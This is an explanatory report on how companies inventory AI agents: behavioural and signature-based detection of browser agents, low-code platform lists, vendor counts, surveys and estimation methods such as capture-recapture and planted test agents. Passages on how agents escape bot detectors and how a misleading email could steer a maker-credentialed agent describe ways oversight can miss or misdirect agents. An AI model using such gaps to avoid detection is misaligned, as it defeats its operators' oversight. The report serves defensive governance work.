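Several studies from 2026 tried to recognise agents by how they type, scroll and move the pointer, or by other traces of a visit. None of those below took place inside a company. They used test or public websites, and Choudhary and colleagues also relied on existing recordings of people and on simulated bots:

| Study | Agents | People | Scripted bots |
|---|---|---|---|
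| Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria | Seven real agents, 1,000 trials each | 56 students | None |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Claude with Playwright, 1,025 sessions | 3,000 recorded sessions | 2,000 simulated sessions |
| Xu and Li | Three real agents, 216 visits | 12 people, 72 visits | Six scripts, 432 visits |
| Fayolle and colleagues | Six real agents | Researchers' own computers | Scrapers and automation frameworks |

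Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria tested the seven agents in the earlier table of where agents run. Each agent booked a flight, shopped and wrote a forum post on an artificial website. A classifier trained on behaviour separated the agents from people and from one another almost perfectly, with an average F1 score of 0.999. A classifier that used only browser properties scored 0.82, partly because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome could look identical on the same computer. The bot detection that Cloudflare sells to websites caught only one of the seven agents.

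Much of the difference is in typing. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted whole passages into a field. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus pressed keys one at a time, but with average gaps of one to ten milliseconds between keys. People typed more slowly and much less regularly. In the invoice example, an amount that appears in a single step suggests that software filled in the field, but a fixed script or a clerk who pastes the amount can produce the same result.

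Pointer movement varies more between agents. In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), agents generally relied on the keyboard more than the mouse, but Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, which work from screenshots, moved the pointer from one click to the next. Skyvern's mix of keystrokes and pointer movement resembled a person's. A detection rule based on the pointer jumping straight to a button would miss some of these agents.

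Choudhary and colleagues trained four detectors with only two categories, people and bots, and tested them on Claude's sessions. Three of the detectors classified 30, 35 and 39 per cent of the sessions as people, while the fourth classified all of them as bots. When the researchers added agents as a third category in training, none of their detectors missed an agent in any of 30 runs.

That result is less helpful for an inventory than it seems, because the detector may recognise Playwright rather than a model. Choudhary and colleagues trace the signal to Playwright, which doesn't produce the same stream of mouse events as a physical mouse. They also designed four measures to capture the pauses while a model chooses its next action, but the detector still caught every agent without them. An invoice script that uses Playwright could look the same as an agent. The study can't rule this out because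 its bots were random samples from assumed distributions, not running scripts.

### Telling agents from scripts

Xu and Li's test is more relevant because they ran real scripts and real agents on the same shopping site. The agents were Browser Use, Playwright MCP (an MCP server that lets a model control a browser) and Codex Computer Use. Two of the six scripts imitated agents by using Browser Use or Playwright MCP, but they followed fixed rules. The real agents differ from these two scripts in much the same way that Tom's agent differs from an RPA script.

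They trained four standard classifiers on two shopping tasks and tested them on a third, rotating the tasks. All four recognised every one of the 24 test visits by people. The errors were between scripts and agents:

| Classifier | Scripts taken for agents, of 360 | Agents taken for scripts, of 216 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 47 | 0 |
| Support vector machine | 46 | 0 |
| XGBoost | 0 | 7 |
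| Random forest | 0 | 0 |

The totals understate how badly logistic regression did on its worst task. All 47 of its errors came from one of the three tasks, choosing a wireless mouse, where it misclassified 39 per cent of the 120 script visits. A company has hundreds of applications and jobs, so a detector would constantly have to handle tasks that weren't in its training data. It would also have to handle new programs, whereas Xu and Li used the same scripts and agents in training and testing.

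Timing helped distinguish agents in this test, where the median gap between requests was 3.2 seconds for agents, 0.4 seconds for scripts and 0.6 seconds for people. Xu and Li still consider such patterns unreliable because they are easy to alter. An RPA developer might add a three-second wait because the accounts system is slow.

The model can also affect an agent's pattern of actions. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) describes a classifier that tells models apart even when they all control the browser through the same tool. This suggests that a detector could learn something about the model itself, but the paper compares agents with each other, not with scripts.

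The perfect score on people should also be treated with caution, because the 24 visits came from only four participants. Even if the visits were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 12 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In a company where staff open 10,000 invoice sessions a month, that would mean up to 1,200 false alarms a month. The company would also have to record how each employee types and moves the mouse, which is a lot of monitoring just to build an inventory of agents.

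Xu and Li also tested a more direct method, in which a website asks the visitor a question about a long passage of text. Eight language models answered 96.5 per cent of the questions correctly, while two simple scripts answered 21 and 4 per cent correctly. A correct answer is evidence that a model took part, provided the visitor isn't a person. But a script could send just that question to a model and then continue with its fixed steps.

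### Signed requests

An agent can also identify itself. Web Bot Auth is a proposed system for this, and Meunier and Major (2026) set out its current draft in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. It works in three steps:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the web address.
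3. The website fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.

The session tells a company only that Tom was logged in to the accounts system, and the signature could show which service acted for him. That would give the company two fields of an inventory entry, as long as the accounts system, or a proxy in front of it, checks signatures and keeps the result.

A valid signature proves only that somebody with the private key signed the request. In their draft, Meunier and Major use "agent" for any client software that sends signed requests, including cURL, a simple download tool with no AI model. An RPA script could therefore sign its requests too. They also say that an unsigned request doesn't show whether a person or a program sent it.

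Few agents identify themselves so far. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reviewed 30 agents and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. It found no documentation of default AI disclosure for 21 of them, and six presented themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. A company can ask its suppliers to add signatures, but it would have to issue identities itself for the agents it builds.

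## Agents built by non-engineers on low-code platforms

Employees who don't write code build many of a company's own agents. A facilities manager can build one in an afternoon on a platform the company already pays for, without a repository, an installer or a purchase. But the platform has to store the agent's instructions and connections to run it, so an administrator can often get a better list of agents from the platform than from a search of laptops or code.

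### How an employee builds an agent

Suppose Leila manages office equipment and gets 30 emails a day asking for monitors, chairs and headsets. She could build an agent to handle them in Microsoft Copilot Studio:

1. She writes instructions, such as "Settle each equipment request. Ask the employee's manager if it costs more than £200."
2. She adds knowledge, such as the stock list and the purchasing policy.
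3. She picks the actions that the agent may take from connectors, which are ready-made links to services such as Excel and Outlook.
4. She chooses a trigger, such as a chat message from a colleague or the arrival of an email.
5. She shares the agent with a few colleagues, a group or the whole company.

An administrator has to approve an agent before it becomes available across the company, but Microsoft also lets employees share agents directly with colleagues.

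Salesforce's Agentforce and ServiceNow let customers build agents inside software they already use for sales or support. On n8n, an automation platform that a company can run on its own servers, the maker draws a diagram of connected steps, called nodes. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes an n8n workflow that checks a Gmail account every 15 minutes, uses a model to sort the new messages, and saves a draft reply to each one.

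### Why searches for unapproved applications miss it

Products that look for shadow AI usually search for signs that an employee has started to use a new service. If Leila had signed up for an outside service to handle the requests, she would probably have left several. Her Copilot Studio agent may leave none:

| Evidence | Outside service | Copilot Studio agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | A login to an unfamiliar service | Her usual Microsoft login |
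| Installation | Perhaps a browser extension | None |
| Payment | A subscription on her expenses | Possibly none, under an existing licence |
| Consent | Permission for the service to read her mailbox | Possibly none, if the company already allows the connector |

Identity records can help find these agents, but they are incomplete. Microsoft gives newer Copilot Studio agents their own identity in Entra, its directory of users and applications. Older agents may have only an application registration. Microsoft says that agents from Agent Builder, a simpler tool inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, have neither, so a search of Entra would miss all of them. Google Cloud says that administrators of Gemini Enterprise can see an agent's own identity only if its publisher has made it available.

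Some identity vendors therefore also collect data from other sources. SailPoint describes a registry that lists agents found on platforms, browsers and laptops, and marks those without an owner. This is the vendor's own description and does not show how many agents the product finds.

### What the platforms' records contain

Copilot Studio is part of Power Platform, Microsoft's family of low-code products. Microsoft's *Power Platform inventory* describes a list of every agent that employees have created in Copilot Studio or Agent Builder, along with their apps and automated flows. The list includes drafts and personal agents that nobody else can use. Changes appear within about 20 minutes, without anyone having to register anything.

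Topedia's *Power Platform Inventory now includes all Flows and Copilot Studio Lite Agents* (2025) reported that Microsoft would finish adding flows and Agent Builder agents to the inventory by 20 December 2025. A company that last exported its inventory before then should export it again.

Microsoft also has a list in the Microsoft 365 admin center, which covers agents that are available to employees. The two lists answer different questions:

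| | Power Platform inventory | Microsoft 365 admin center |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Yes | No |
| Agents from SharePoint, Foundry and outside suppliers | No | Yes |
| Owner | Yes | Yes |
| Connections | Connectors and their operations, in preview | Data sources and custom actions, for custom agents |
| Sharing | Number of people and groups | Who can install or use the agent |
| Last use | No field | Some activity, in a view called Agent Map |

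Suppose employees have built 400 agents on Power Platform and shared 150 of them. The company also has 60 shared agents from SharePoint and Foundry and 40 from Microsoft and other suppliers, which makes 500 in total. The Power Platform inventory will show only the 400 built there. The admin center will show 250, because it omits the unshared Power Platform agents. A company that relies on either list alone will miss at least 100 agents.

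The Power Platform list also has technical gaps. It omits chatbots from the first version of Copilot Studio, which have a separate page. If an agent has more than 200 connectors, the list shows a random 200. If Leila adds a connector to a published agent, the list won't show it until she publishes the new version. An administrator who wants usage figures can install an add-on. Microsoft's *Monitor agents using Agent Inventory in Copilot Studio Kit* says it shows each agent's use over the past 30 days. The add-on covers only the parts of the platform that its account has permission to inspect.

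Other platforms have similar lists. MuleSoft, an integration company owned by Salesforce, describes a scanner that regularly copies Agentforce agents into a central registry. Each entry has a name, a description, other details from Salesforce and the time of the last scan. MuleSoft's announcement doesn't mention drafts or whether the details include the owner, so a buyer should check both. Nintex's *Agentflows list* states that administrators can see every "agentflow" in their company's account and filter by owner or last editor. Automation Anywhere gives its most senior administrators a read-only list of all agents, with their full configuration, project and team.

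Workflows on n8n are a useful record because users can export each one as a file that contains its nodes, settings and connections. Tang and colleagues analysed thousands of these files without running any of them. The files don't show how often a workflow ran or what happened when it did.

### Three ways to handle an equipment request

A platform's list can contain many things that aren't agents. Here are three automations that Leila might build, in simplified form:

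```
APPROVAL FLOW
when a request form arrives:
    if form.cost is over £200: ask the manager to approve
    if approved or under the limit: add a row to the orders sheet
    email the employee

FLOW WITH A MODEL STEP
when a request email arrives:
    item, cost = model(email, "Extract the item and its cost")
    continue as in the approval flow

AGENT
when a request email arrives:
    the model reads the instructions and the email
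    repeat until the model has finished:
        the model picks a connector: stock list, orders sheet,
            message to the manager, or email to the employee
        the platform runs it and returns the result
```

If an employee asks for a monitor and the stockroom has a spare, both flows will order a new one, because Leila didn't include a step to check the stock. The agent might look at the stock list first and offer the employee the spare. It might also treat two £150 monitors as separate requests and skip the manager's approval.

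Power Platform lists flows separately from agents, so a company can usually set aside approval flows and flows with a model step. It can then check each agent's `orchestration` setting, which is either "Classic" or "Generative". In Classic mode, the maker writes the conversation as a tree of questions and answers. In Generative mode, a model selects actions and topics, which are pieces of conversation the maker has prepared. Power Platform lists a chatbot in Classic mode as an agent, although it is closer to a fixed workflow.

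The generative orchestration setting isn't enough to tell an agent from ordinary software. Robinson and Geiszler explain in their conference presentation *A New Way of Building! Child Agents, Instructions, and Descriptions* that new agents use generative orchestration by default, so an assistant that only answers questions about the staff handbook may have the same setting as Leila's agent. An administrator should also check which connector operations the agent can use, and when. If `whenCanBeUsed` is "Anytime", the model can choose the operation freely. If it is "ViaDirectReferenceOnly", the operation runs only where the maker has placed it in a topic, although the model may still choose that topic.

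An agent with "Generative" orchestration and at least one enabled tool marked "Anytime" very likely qualifies as an agent in the strict sense. An agent without these settings may still qualify, because the inventory gives details only for connectors, and an agent can also act through other agents. Microsoft still labels these fields as previews, so they may change.

Microsoft uses a less strict definition of an agent for the total on its dashboard, counting any "AI-powered entity" that can perform tasks or interactions with some autonomy, using instructions, knowledge and tools.

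### What public n8n workflows contain

n8n has no single setting like `orchestration`. The best evidence is an "AI Agent" node with a tool attached to it, and both are visible in the exported file. A loop in the diagram is weak evidence, as it is in source code.

Two independent studies have measured how people combine these parts. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,803 public n8n templates in July 2026 and found an AI step in 5,541 (51 per cent) and an AI Agent node in 3,683 (34 per cent). A company with the same mix of workflows would count 50 per cent more agents if it included every workflow with an AI step rather than only those with an AI Agent node.

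Even the lower total may be too high, because a maker can use an AI Agent node without giving it any tools. Tang and colleagues studied 6,003 public workflows that contain a language model and identified 8,849 groups of connected AI components. Of these groups, 37 per cent contained only a model, and another 20 per cent contained a model and a parser, which puts the model's answer into a fixed format. The three most common combinations with both a model and a tool made up 19 per cent. The groups include simple model calls as well as AI Agent nodes, so the figures don't show what share of AI Agent nodes have no tools, but they suggest that many makers use a model for a single step.

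A fixed flow with a model step can still do damage. Tang and colleagues traced the model's output through each workflow and found 4,268 in which it could reach an external action, such as sending an email or changing a database. Only 167 of these (3.9 per cent) had a person approve the action, and 1,592 had no approval, check or other logic between the output and the action. A security team may therefore want to review some fixed flows even if it doesn't list them as agents.

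The true share with human approval could be higher, since Tang and colleagues counted only explicit approval steps. Both studies used public templates, many of which are examples or tutorials, and a company may add approvals before it uses one. Independent security tests of low-code agents inside companies seem to be lacking, so nobody can say how often these designs cause harm.

### Duplicates, abandoned agents and makers who leave

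Leila's colleagues may like her agent and build their own versions. If five departments each have one, the inventory should keep five entries, because each version may have different connections and a different owner. One person can still review them together. Tang and colleagues removed near-duplicates from their sample by comparing the structure, node types and settings of the workflows, and a company could group its own workflows the same way.

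An agent can also appear twice if a company merges several lists. Names are a poor way to match entries, because dozens of people may call an agent "Meeting notes", and Entra identities don't work for Agent Builder agents. The company should therefore keep each platform's own identifier in the inventory.

Abandoned agents are harder to recognise. The Power Platform list has no date of last use, and its "Modified on" column doesn't work for agents. The date of last publication is a poor substitute, because an agent last published in January may still handle 30 emails a day in October. The add-on's figures cover 30 days, so an agent for the year-end accounts would look abandoned for most of the year. Drafts still unpublished six months after their creation are safer to delete, once somebody has asked the maker.

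When a maker leaves, the agent may keep running with nobody who understands it. Administrators can use Microsoft's Agent Map to filter for agents without an owner, and the admin center to assign a new one. They should preferably act before the maker leaves, by comparing the owners in the inventory with the personnel department's list of departures. For flows, however, the "Owner" column shows the person who created the flow and doesn't change when somebody else takes over. If Leila hands a flow to Ahmed and then leaves, the list will still name Leila, and an administrator might wrongly treat the flow as abandoned.

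### Agents that run with their maker's access

Giving an agent a new owner doesn't necessarily change whose access it uses. The Power Platform inventory records whose connection the agent uses for each connector operation, in a field called `connectionProvider`. "User" means the person using the agent supplies the credentials, and "Maker" means the agent uses a connection that its maker set up.

Suppose Leila can open a confidential file of supplier prices. She connects her agent to the file and shares the agent with 40 colleagues, who can't open the file themselves. With the "User" setting, the connection fails for them, but with the "Maker" setting, the agent can use Leila's access to answer questions about the prices from any of them.

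Agents that respond to events have no user to supply credentials. Microsoft states that these agents, and any tools they call in response, currently use only the maker's credentials. If an email triggers Leila's agent while she is asleep, the agent acts with her access, and a misleading email could lead it to place an order she would have refused.

An administrator can search for agents with the riskiest combinations of settings in a few minutes. These include agents with a "Maker" connection that are open to the whole company (shown in the inventory's `entireTenant` field) or that don't require users to sign in. The results are a better place to start than an alphabetical list, though they don't prove that anybody has misused an agent.

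### What companies learned from spreadsheets

Companies had a similar problem with spreadsheets long before language models. Office staff built spreadsheets to fill gaps in company systems, and some became essential to the accounts. Auditors and regulators then wanted to know which ones mattered, and companies tried to make inventories.

*Controlling End User Computing Applications* (Chambers and Hamill, 2008) describes how a mid-sized international bank asked all its managers to list the spreadsheets, databases and other tools that their staff had built for critical work. Some managers listed too many and others too few. Several highly critical tools were on nobody's list because nobody felt that they owned them. Some tools were so familiar that staff no longer thought of them as applications. The bank suspended the project after a change of executives, and neither the IT department nor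 the operational risk department was willing to run it.

Turner (2019), in *Defining and Adopting an EUC Policy*, describes how the insurer Wesleyan, which had about 1,500 employees, inventoried its end-user computing (EUC) applications. In 2018 it sent a short assessment to about 200 managers, and 46 replied that their department had none. By November, the inventory contained 158 applications, of which 22 needed better controls or replacement. At the end of the year, seven departments had 85 per cent of the entries.

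That concentration partly reflects how much each department reported. Wesleyan's Accounting Operations department used thousands of spreadsheets but had submitted only eight by the end of 2018. By the following May it had submitted 60, after agreeing to assess one spreadsheet of each kind. A low count may therefore mean only that a department has barely started reporting.

Wesleyan decided against scanning its file store because there could be several million files and only a few would need assessment. *Strategies for Addressing Spreadsheet Compliance Challenges* (2007) warns that an inventory may return hundreds of thousands of spreadsheets, few of them critical. Such inventories also go out of date quickly. In the company described in *A Practical Approach to Managing Spreadsheet Risk in a Global Business* (2010), staff created spreadsheets every day and retired them almost as often.

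Low-code agents are easier to find than spreadsheets because the platform already has a list of them. Wesleyan learned only from a tip-off that the only person who could maintain an important set of spreadsheets was leaving within a month. A company could find similar cases among its low-code agents by checking their owners against a list of departing staff. But the platform can't show how important an agent is to the business. Wesleyan had to ask its staff about this, which took about ten minutes per application in its pilots.

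Agents can also cause harm in ways most spreadsheets can't. A spreadsheet usually does nothing until somebody opens it, whereas Leila's agent can place an order whenever an email arrives. Wesleyan's measure of complexity, based on formulas, links and macros, would work badly for agents. Leila's instructions are two sentences long, so her agent would look simple even if it could spend the company's money. Chambers and Hamill preferred to judge a tool by the loss it could cause, because even a simple spreadsheet was dangerous in a bank where single transactions could exceed €1 billion. Their approach suits agents better, and a company can get much of the information it needs for this from the connector list.

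## Company counts and surveys, and how to estimate what they miss

A low-code platform can list the agents built on it, but no single record covers every agent in a company. Some companies have announced totals, and suppliers have surveyed thousands of executives about how well they keep track of their agents. These figures are in different units and leave out whatever nobody found or reported. A company can better estimate its own total by comparing two lists of agents, planting test agents for its scanners to find, and examining a few teams closely.

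### Counts from four companies

In August 2026, a Fortune 500 customer of the security software company CrowdStrike switched on agent discovery and found 18,000 agents active on its endpoints, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. It had approved only 300. CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, opened a keynote speech with these figures, according to *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026). CrowdStrike would not say how many of the other 17,700 agents were shadow AI.

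Part of the gap may come from counting different things. CrowdStrike says customers can set permissions by agent type, while its scanner also records where each agent runs and who uses it. If the 300 were approved types and the 18,000 were installations, an average of 60 installations per type would account for all 18,000. However, many of the agents may well have been unapproved.

CrowdStrike has an obvious interest in a large number, because the keynote introduced Falcon Guardian, the product that includes this discovery. CrowdStrike mainly sells endpoint software, and its launch statement calls the endpoint "the only enforcement point with complete execution visibility". But the customer's true total could be higher than 18,000, because an endpoint scan misses low-code agents that run in the cloud. In an investor briefing, CrowdStrike gave a ratio of roughly 90 agents per employee, citing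 outside research that it didn't identify. At that ratio, a company with 18,000 agents would have only 200 employees, far too few for a Fortune 500 company, so the two figures probably count different things.

Landymore's *Oops* relays figures that executives at two other companies gave to the *Wall Street Journal*. Madhu Narasimhan, chief information officer of the kidney-care company DaVita, said that employees had created over 10,000 agents. That total could include agents that people tried once and abandoned, as well as many copies of the same idea. An executive at Magnum Ice Cream expects such duplication at his own company because anybody can now build an agent.

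At FICO, which sells credit scores and analytics software, 3,500 employees create dozens of agents a day, according to its chief customer officer. Two dozen a day would add up to 6,000 in a year of 250 working days. The number of agents still in use depends on how quickly people abandon them.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives "over 30,000" for the whole company. If Mint's wording is accurate, Anthropic's total is higher, because agents on other platforms would add to it. Anthropic sells the models behind these agents, so heavy use inside the company is also good publicity.

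A count of agents running at one time depends on how long each one runs:

average number running = starts per hour × average length of a run in hours

A company that keeps 30,000 agents running at once would have to start 90,000 an hour if each ran for 20 minutes, but only 3,750 an hour if each ran for eight hours.

| Company | Count | What it measures | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's customer | 18,000 | Agents active on endpoints | The supplier of the scanner |
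| DaVita | Over 10,000 | Agents that employees have created | DaVita's chief information officer |
| FICO | Dozens a day | New agents | FICO's chief customer officer |
| Anthropic | About 30,000 | Agents running at one time on one platform | Anthropic |

Nobody can rank the four companies from these figures. The company in the first section had one agent definition installed on 600 laptops, and each laptop ran it four times a day. If each run lasted 20 minutes, about 100 would be running at any one time during an eight-hour day. That company could truthfully report one agent created, 600 installed or 100 running.

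### Surveys of executives

In an article on agent sprawl, IBM states that only 18 per cent of organisations keep a current and complete inventory of their AI agents. The article attributes the figure to IBM's research institute but gives neither the sample nor the question asked. Dubai Future Foundation and IBM's *AI in Motion* (2026) gives the same percentage for organisations with "a complete AI inventory", which could also cover chatbots and forecasting models. The two figures probably come from the same survey. If so, the 18 per cent may refer to inventories of AI systems in general, and the share of organisations with a complete inventory of agents is unknown.

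Executives are also poorly placed to judge whether a list is complete. An executive whose company has never searched for unlisted agents might honestly say that its list is complete, while one whose company scans every week knows about the gaps and says that it isn't. IBM has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells watsonx Orchestrate, a product for managing agents that the article on agent sprawl recommends.

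In a separate survey with a clearer method, IBM (2026) and the research firm Oxford Economics questioned 2,000 senior technology executives across 19 industries between January and April 2026. Seventy per cent said that teams in their business were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track. This is evidence that executives feel they are losing track, but it concerns technology in general and doesn't measure how many agents they have missed.

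The full report, IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), defines an agent broadly, as an AI system that can start, coordinate or carry out a series of actions with little human involvement. The email-labelling workflow from the first section could easily qualify. The executives surveyed expected an average of 1,661 agents by 2027, an increase of 38 per cent, which implies they had about 1,200 at the time of the survey. Their organisations had an average of 33,500 employees, so these figures are a poor benchmark for a smaller company.

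The IBM Institute for Business Value report puts expected growth at 38 per cent overall but at 60 to 87 per cent across regions. Growth in a total can't be lower than growth in all its parts, so the institute must have calculated the two differently. The regional figures may be averages of each company's growth rate, which would give a small company that goes from two agents to ten as much weight as a large one.

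Other surveys give much lower averages. IBM quotes an average of 12 or more agents per organisation from a 2026 report by Salesforce, which sells the Agentforce platform. Differences in company size might explain part of the hundredfold gap between 12 and 1,200, but the respondents were more likely counting different things.

The research and advisory firm Gartner found that 13 per cent of organisations think they have the right governance for AI agents, according to *Gartner Predicts AI Agent Sprawl and Outlines Prevention Steps* (Mousicos, 2026). Landymore and IBM repeat the figure without giving the sample or the survey's wording. The figure measures confidence, and a company could be confident about its rules without knowing where its agents are. Gartner also has a commercial interest in the figure, because it is likely to worry the executives who buy Gartner's advice.

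### Gartner's forecast of 150,000 agents

Gartner also predicts that the average Fortune 500 company will have more than 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025, as IDM's *Gartner Identifies Six Steps to Manage AI Agent Sprawl* reports. This is a forecast, so it shouldn't appear in a table next to CrowdStrike's or DaVita's count.

The forecast implies that the number of agents will grow at least 10,000-fold in three years, doubling about every 2.7 months. At a steady growth rate, 15 agents in 2025 would become about 320 in 2026, 7,000 in 2027 and 150,000 in 2028. CrowdStrike's customer already had 18,000 in August 2026, and the organisations in IBM's survey averaged about 1,200 a few months earlier.

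These comparisons suggest that the starting figure of 15 uses a much narrower definition of an agent than the later counts do, but they don't refute the forecast, because growth needn't be steady. Perhaps the 15 includes only agents that a central department had deployed, while the 150,000 also includes the small ones that employees build for themselves. If so, some of the predicted growth comes from counting more kinds of agent. A company planning its inventory would do better to measure its own growth over six months.

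### Developers' machines

Snyk, which sells security tools for software development, has data from nearly 10,000 developer environments. Canale and Soulis cite its findings that 50.8 per cent of developers had at least one MCP server installed and 43 per cent ran two or more AI coding environments. These figures are better evidence than the surveys because they don't depend on what an executive knows or an employee admits. They still aren't a count of agents, because an MCP server isn't an agent and a developer may never use the agent in a coding environment.

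A list of users can be much shorter than a list of installations. In a company with 1,000 developers who had the same habits as those in Snyk's data, at least 430 people would have 860 coding environments between them. But the developers in Snyk's data may not be typical, particularly if many work for companies that already use its products, and the figures don't apply to accountants or sales staff.

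Snyk also reports that security teams see "roughly a third" of their organisation's real AI footprint. Snyk would need to know the total to calculate that share, and no scanner finds everything, so the figure more likely compares what security teams had listed with what a better search found. Multiplying an inventory by three to estimate the total would therefore be a mistake.

### What employees don't report

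Surveys of employees reach people whom a scanner may miss, but many people hide their use of AI. Canale and Soulis cite two large surveys:

| Survey | Respondents | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and LinkedIn, 2024 | 31,000 | 78% of people who used AI brought their own tools to work, and 52% of those who used it at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks |
| Global study, 2025 | 48,000 | 61% had avoided revealing when they used AI, and 44% admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies |

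Microsoft sells AI tools to employers, so it gains if those tools replace the ones staff bring themselves. Both surveys also asked about AI in general, which for most people probably meant a chatbot. Someone who hides that a chatbot polished her report might be willing to declare an agent that updates the customer database, or she might be even more anxious to hide it.

A company can't use the 61 per cent to correct its own survey. If 39 employees declare an agent, dividing by 0.39 gives 100, but this could be too high because it assumes that everybody who has ever avoided mentioning AI would also deny having an agent. It could also be too low, because people may be less candid with their employer than with an outside researcher.

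Employees also leave out agents without meaning to. A developer may not know that a function from a shared library contains an agent loop, and nobody reports an agent whose maker has left the company. Executives know even less. Canale and Soulis quote a review of 107 studies of shadow IT (technology that a company's IT department hasn't approved) that found chief information officers "vastly underestimated" how much of it their companies had. This is a good reason to doubt any executive's estimate of unapproved agents.

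Randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, can reduce the incentive to lie. In one version, each employee privately flips a coin. Those who get heads answer yes, and those who get tails say truthfully whether they use an unapproved agent. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 employees answer yes. About 500 of them got heads. The other 100 or so are among the roughly 500 who got tails, so about 20 per cent of employees use an unapproved agent (95 per cent interval, 14 to 26 per cent).

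A yes doesn't expose anybody, because the coin could have caused it. Some people will still lie when they get tails, and the company can't use the method to find out which employees to contact. But if only 50 of the 1,000 have declared an unapproved agent by name, an estimate of about 200 users shows that the declarations are far from complete.

### Estimating a total from two lists

A company can estimate how many agents it has missed with capture–recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. The share of marked fish in the second catch is roughly the share of the lake's fish they caught the first time.

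Suppose that a laptop scan lists 400 agents and a staff survey lists 300, with 120 agents on both lists. The scan found 120 of the survey's 300 agents, or 40 per cent. If it found the same share of all the company's agents, then 400 is 40 per cent of the total:

total ≈ 400 × 300 / 120 = 1,000

Together, the scan and the survey found 400 + 300 − 120 = 580 different agents out of an estimated 1,000, so about 420 remain undetected. Allowing only for chance, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the total is about 880 to 1,110. The company has therefore probably missed at least 300 agents, provided that being on one list doesn't make an agent more or less likely to be on the other.

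That condition often fails. Suppose the company has 1,000 agents, half of them well-known coding agents and half home-made scripts. The scanner recognises coding agents by name, and employees remember to mention them. The scan finds 350 coding agents and 50 scripts, and the survey finds 250 coding agents and 50 scripts. The lists are the same lengths as before, but about 180 agents now appear on both, so the estimated total falls to 667.

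The estimate is too high if the lists cover different populations. Suppose engineers have 500 of the agents and office staff have the other 500. The scanner runs mostly on engineers' laptops, while most survey replies come from office staff. The scan finds 350 of the engineers' agents and 50 of the office staff's, and the survey finds 50 and 250. Only about 60 agents appear on both lists, so the estimate is 2,000, twice the true number.

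| | Lists are independent | Both favour coding agents | Scan favours engineers, survey favours office staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on both lists | 120 | 180 | 60 |
| Different agents found | 580 | 520 | 640 |
| Estimated total | 1,000 | 667 | 2,000 |
| True total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The commit and pull-request records for Codex on GitHub are an extreme case of lists that cover different populations. They barely overlap, so the formula would give a total that is far too high.

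A company can reduce these errors by making a separate estimate for each group. When both lists are more likely to include coding agents than scripts, about 175 of the 180 shared agents are coding agents and five are scripts. The separate estimates are then 350 × 250 / 175 = 500 coding agents and 50 × 50 / 5 = 500 scripts, which gives the correct total of 1,000. But the script estimate depends on only five shared scripts, so chance can change it a lot. An overlap of three would give 833 scripts, and an overlap of eight would give about 310.

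An estimate from two lists also can't account for a kind of agent that appears on neither. If another 500 agents run inside virtual machines that the scanner can't inspect, and their owners don't report them, both lists and the estimate stay the same. With three or more lists, statisticians can model how some lists tend to find the same agents, but they still can't detect an agent that can't appear on any of them. For most companies, the estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high when the lists come from similar searches.

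Errors in the lists also distort the estimate. If 30 of the 120 shared agents have different names in the scan and the survey, and nobody matches them up, the overlap drops to 90 and the estimate rises from 1,000 to about 1,330. If 100 of the scan's 400 entries are ordinary programs that don't appear in the survey, removing them lowers the estimate to 300 × 300 / 120, or 750. Before applying the formula, the company should check a sample of entries and use the same unit in both lists. It should also collect the lists at about the same time, because agents that start or disappear in between can't appear on both.

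Two runs of the same scanner work poorly as the two lists. Both runs will probably find an agent that works all day and miss a script that runs for ten minutes a month. The formula would then give a total only slightly above the number already found, which readers could mistake for proof that the scanner misses very little.

### Planting test agents

A company can measure a scanner's recall directly by planting agents that only the testers know about. Software testers have used a similar method, called error seeding, since the 1970s. They add known faults to a program and count how many the reviewers find.

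Suppose the company plants 20 home-made agents on ordinary laptops and the scanner finds six of them, or 30 per cent. The scanner has also found 50 real home-made agents. If it is equally good at finding real and planted ones, the company has 50 / 0.30, or about 167, real home-made agents. With only 20 planted agents, the scanner's true detection rate could be anywhere from 12 to 54 per cent, so the total could be from about 90 to 420. If the company planted 100 and the scanner found 30, the range would narrow to between about 125 and 235.

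The planted agents need to resemble the real ones in ways that affect detection. They should use several model suppliers, including one that the scanner's catalogue may not cover. Some should run all day and others for ten minutes, and a few should reach the model through an internal library. If every test agent is a Python script that calls OpenAI in a constant loop, the test will probably overstate the scanner's recall. Testers can copy the designs of home-made agents that the company has already found, but those may be easier to detect than the ones it has missed.

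A harmless test agent needs a model account with a small spending limit, invented data, and a tool that only reads the time or writes to a temporary folder. It shouldn't be able to access real customer records or send email outside the company. Each agent should stop automatically on a set date. One person in security should keep a list of the test agents and their locations so that nobody mistakes them for an attack. The staff who run the scanner shouldn't know where the agents are. Employees whose laptops are used in the test should agree to take part and to keep it quiet.

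Planting test agents works for laptop scans, code searches and network records, but it can't test whether employees answer a survey honestly. Recall has to be calculated separately for each kind of agent, because an average can hide large differences between them. For example, a scanner that finds 19 of 20 planted coding agents but only one of 20 planted home-made scripts has an average recall of 50 per cent.

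### Auditing a random sample of teams

An audit can find agents that scanners and surveys miss. An engineer spends a day with a team, asks how it does its regular work, and traces each automated step to the program behind it. She can also check the team's scheduled jobs, low-code accounts and shared folders. Asking "Who prepares the Monday sales report?" may reveal an agent that the team no longer thinks of as software.

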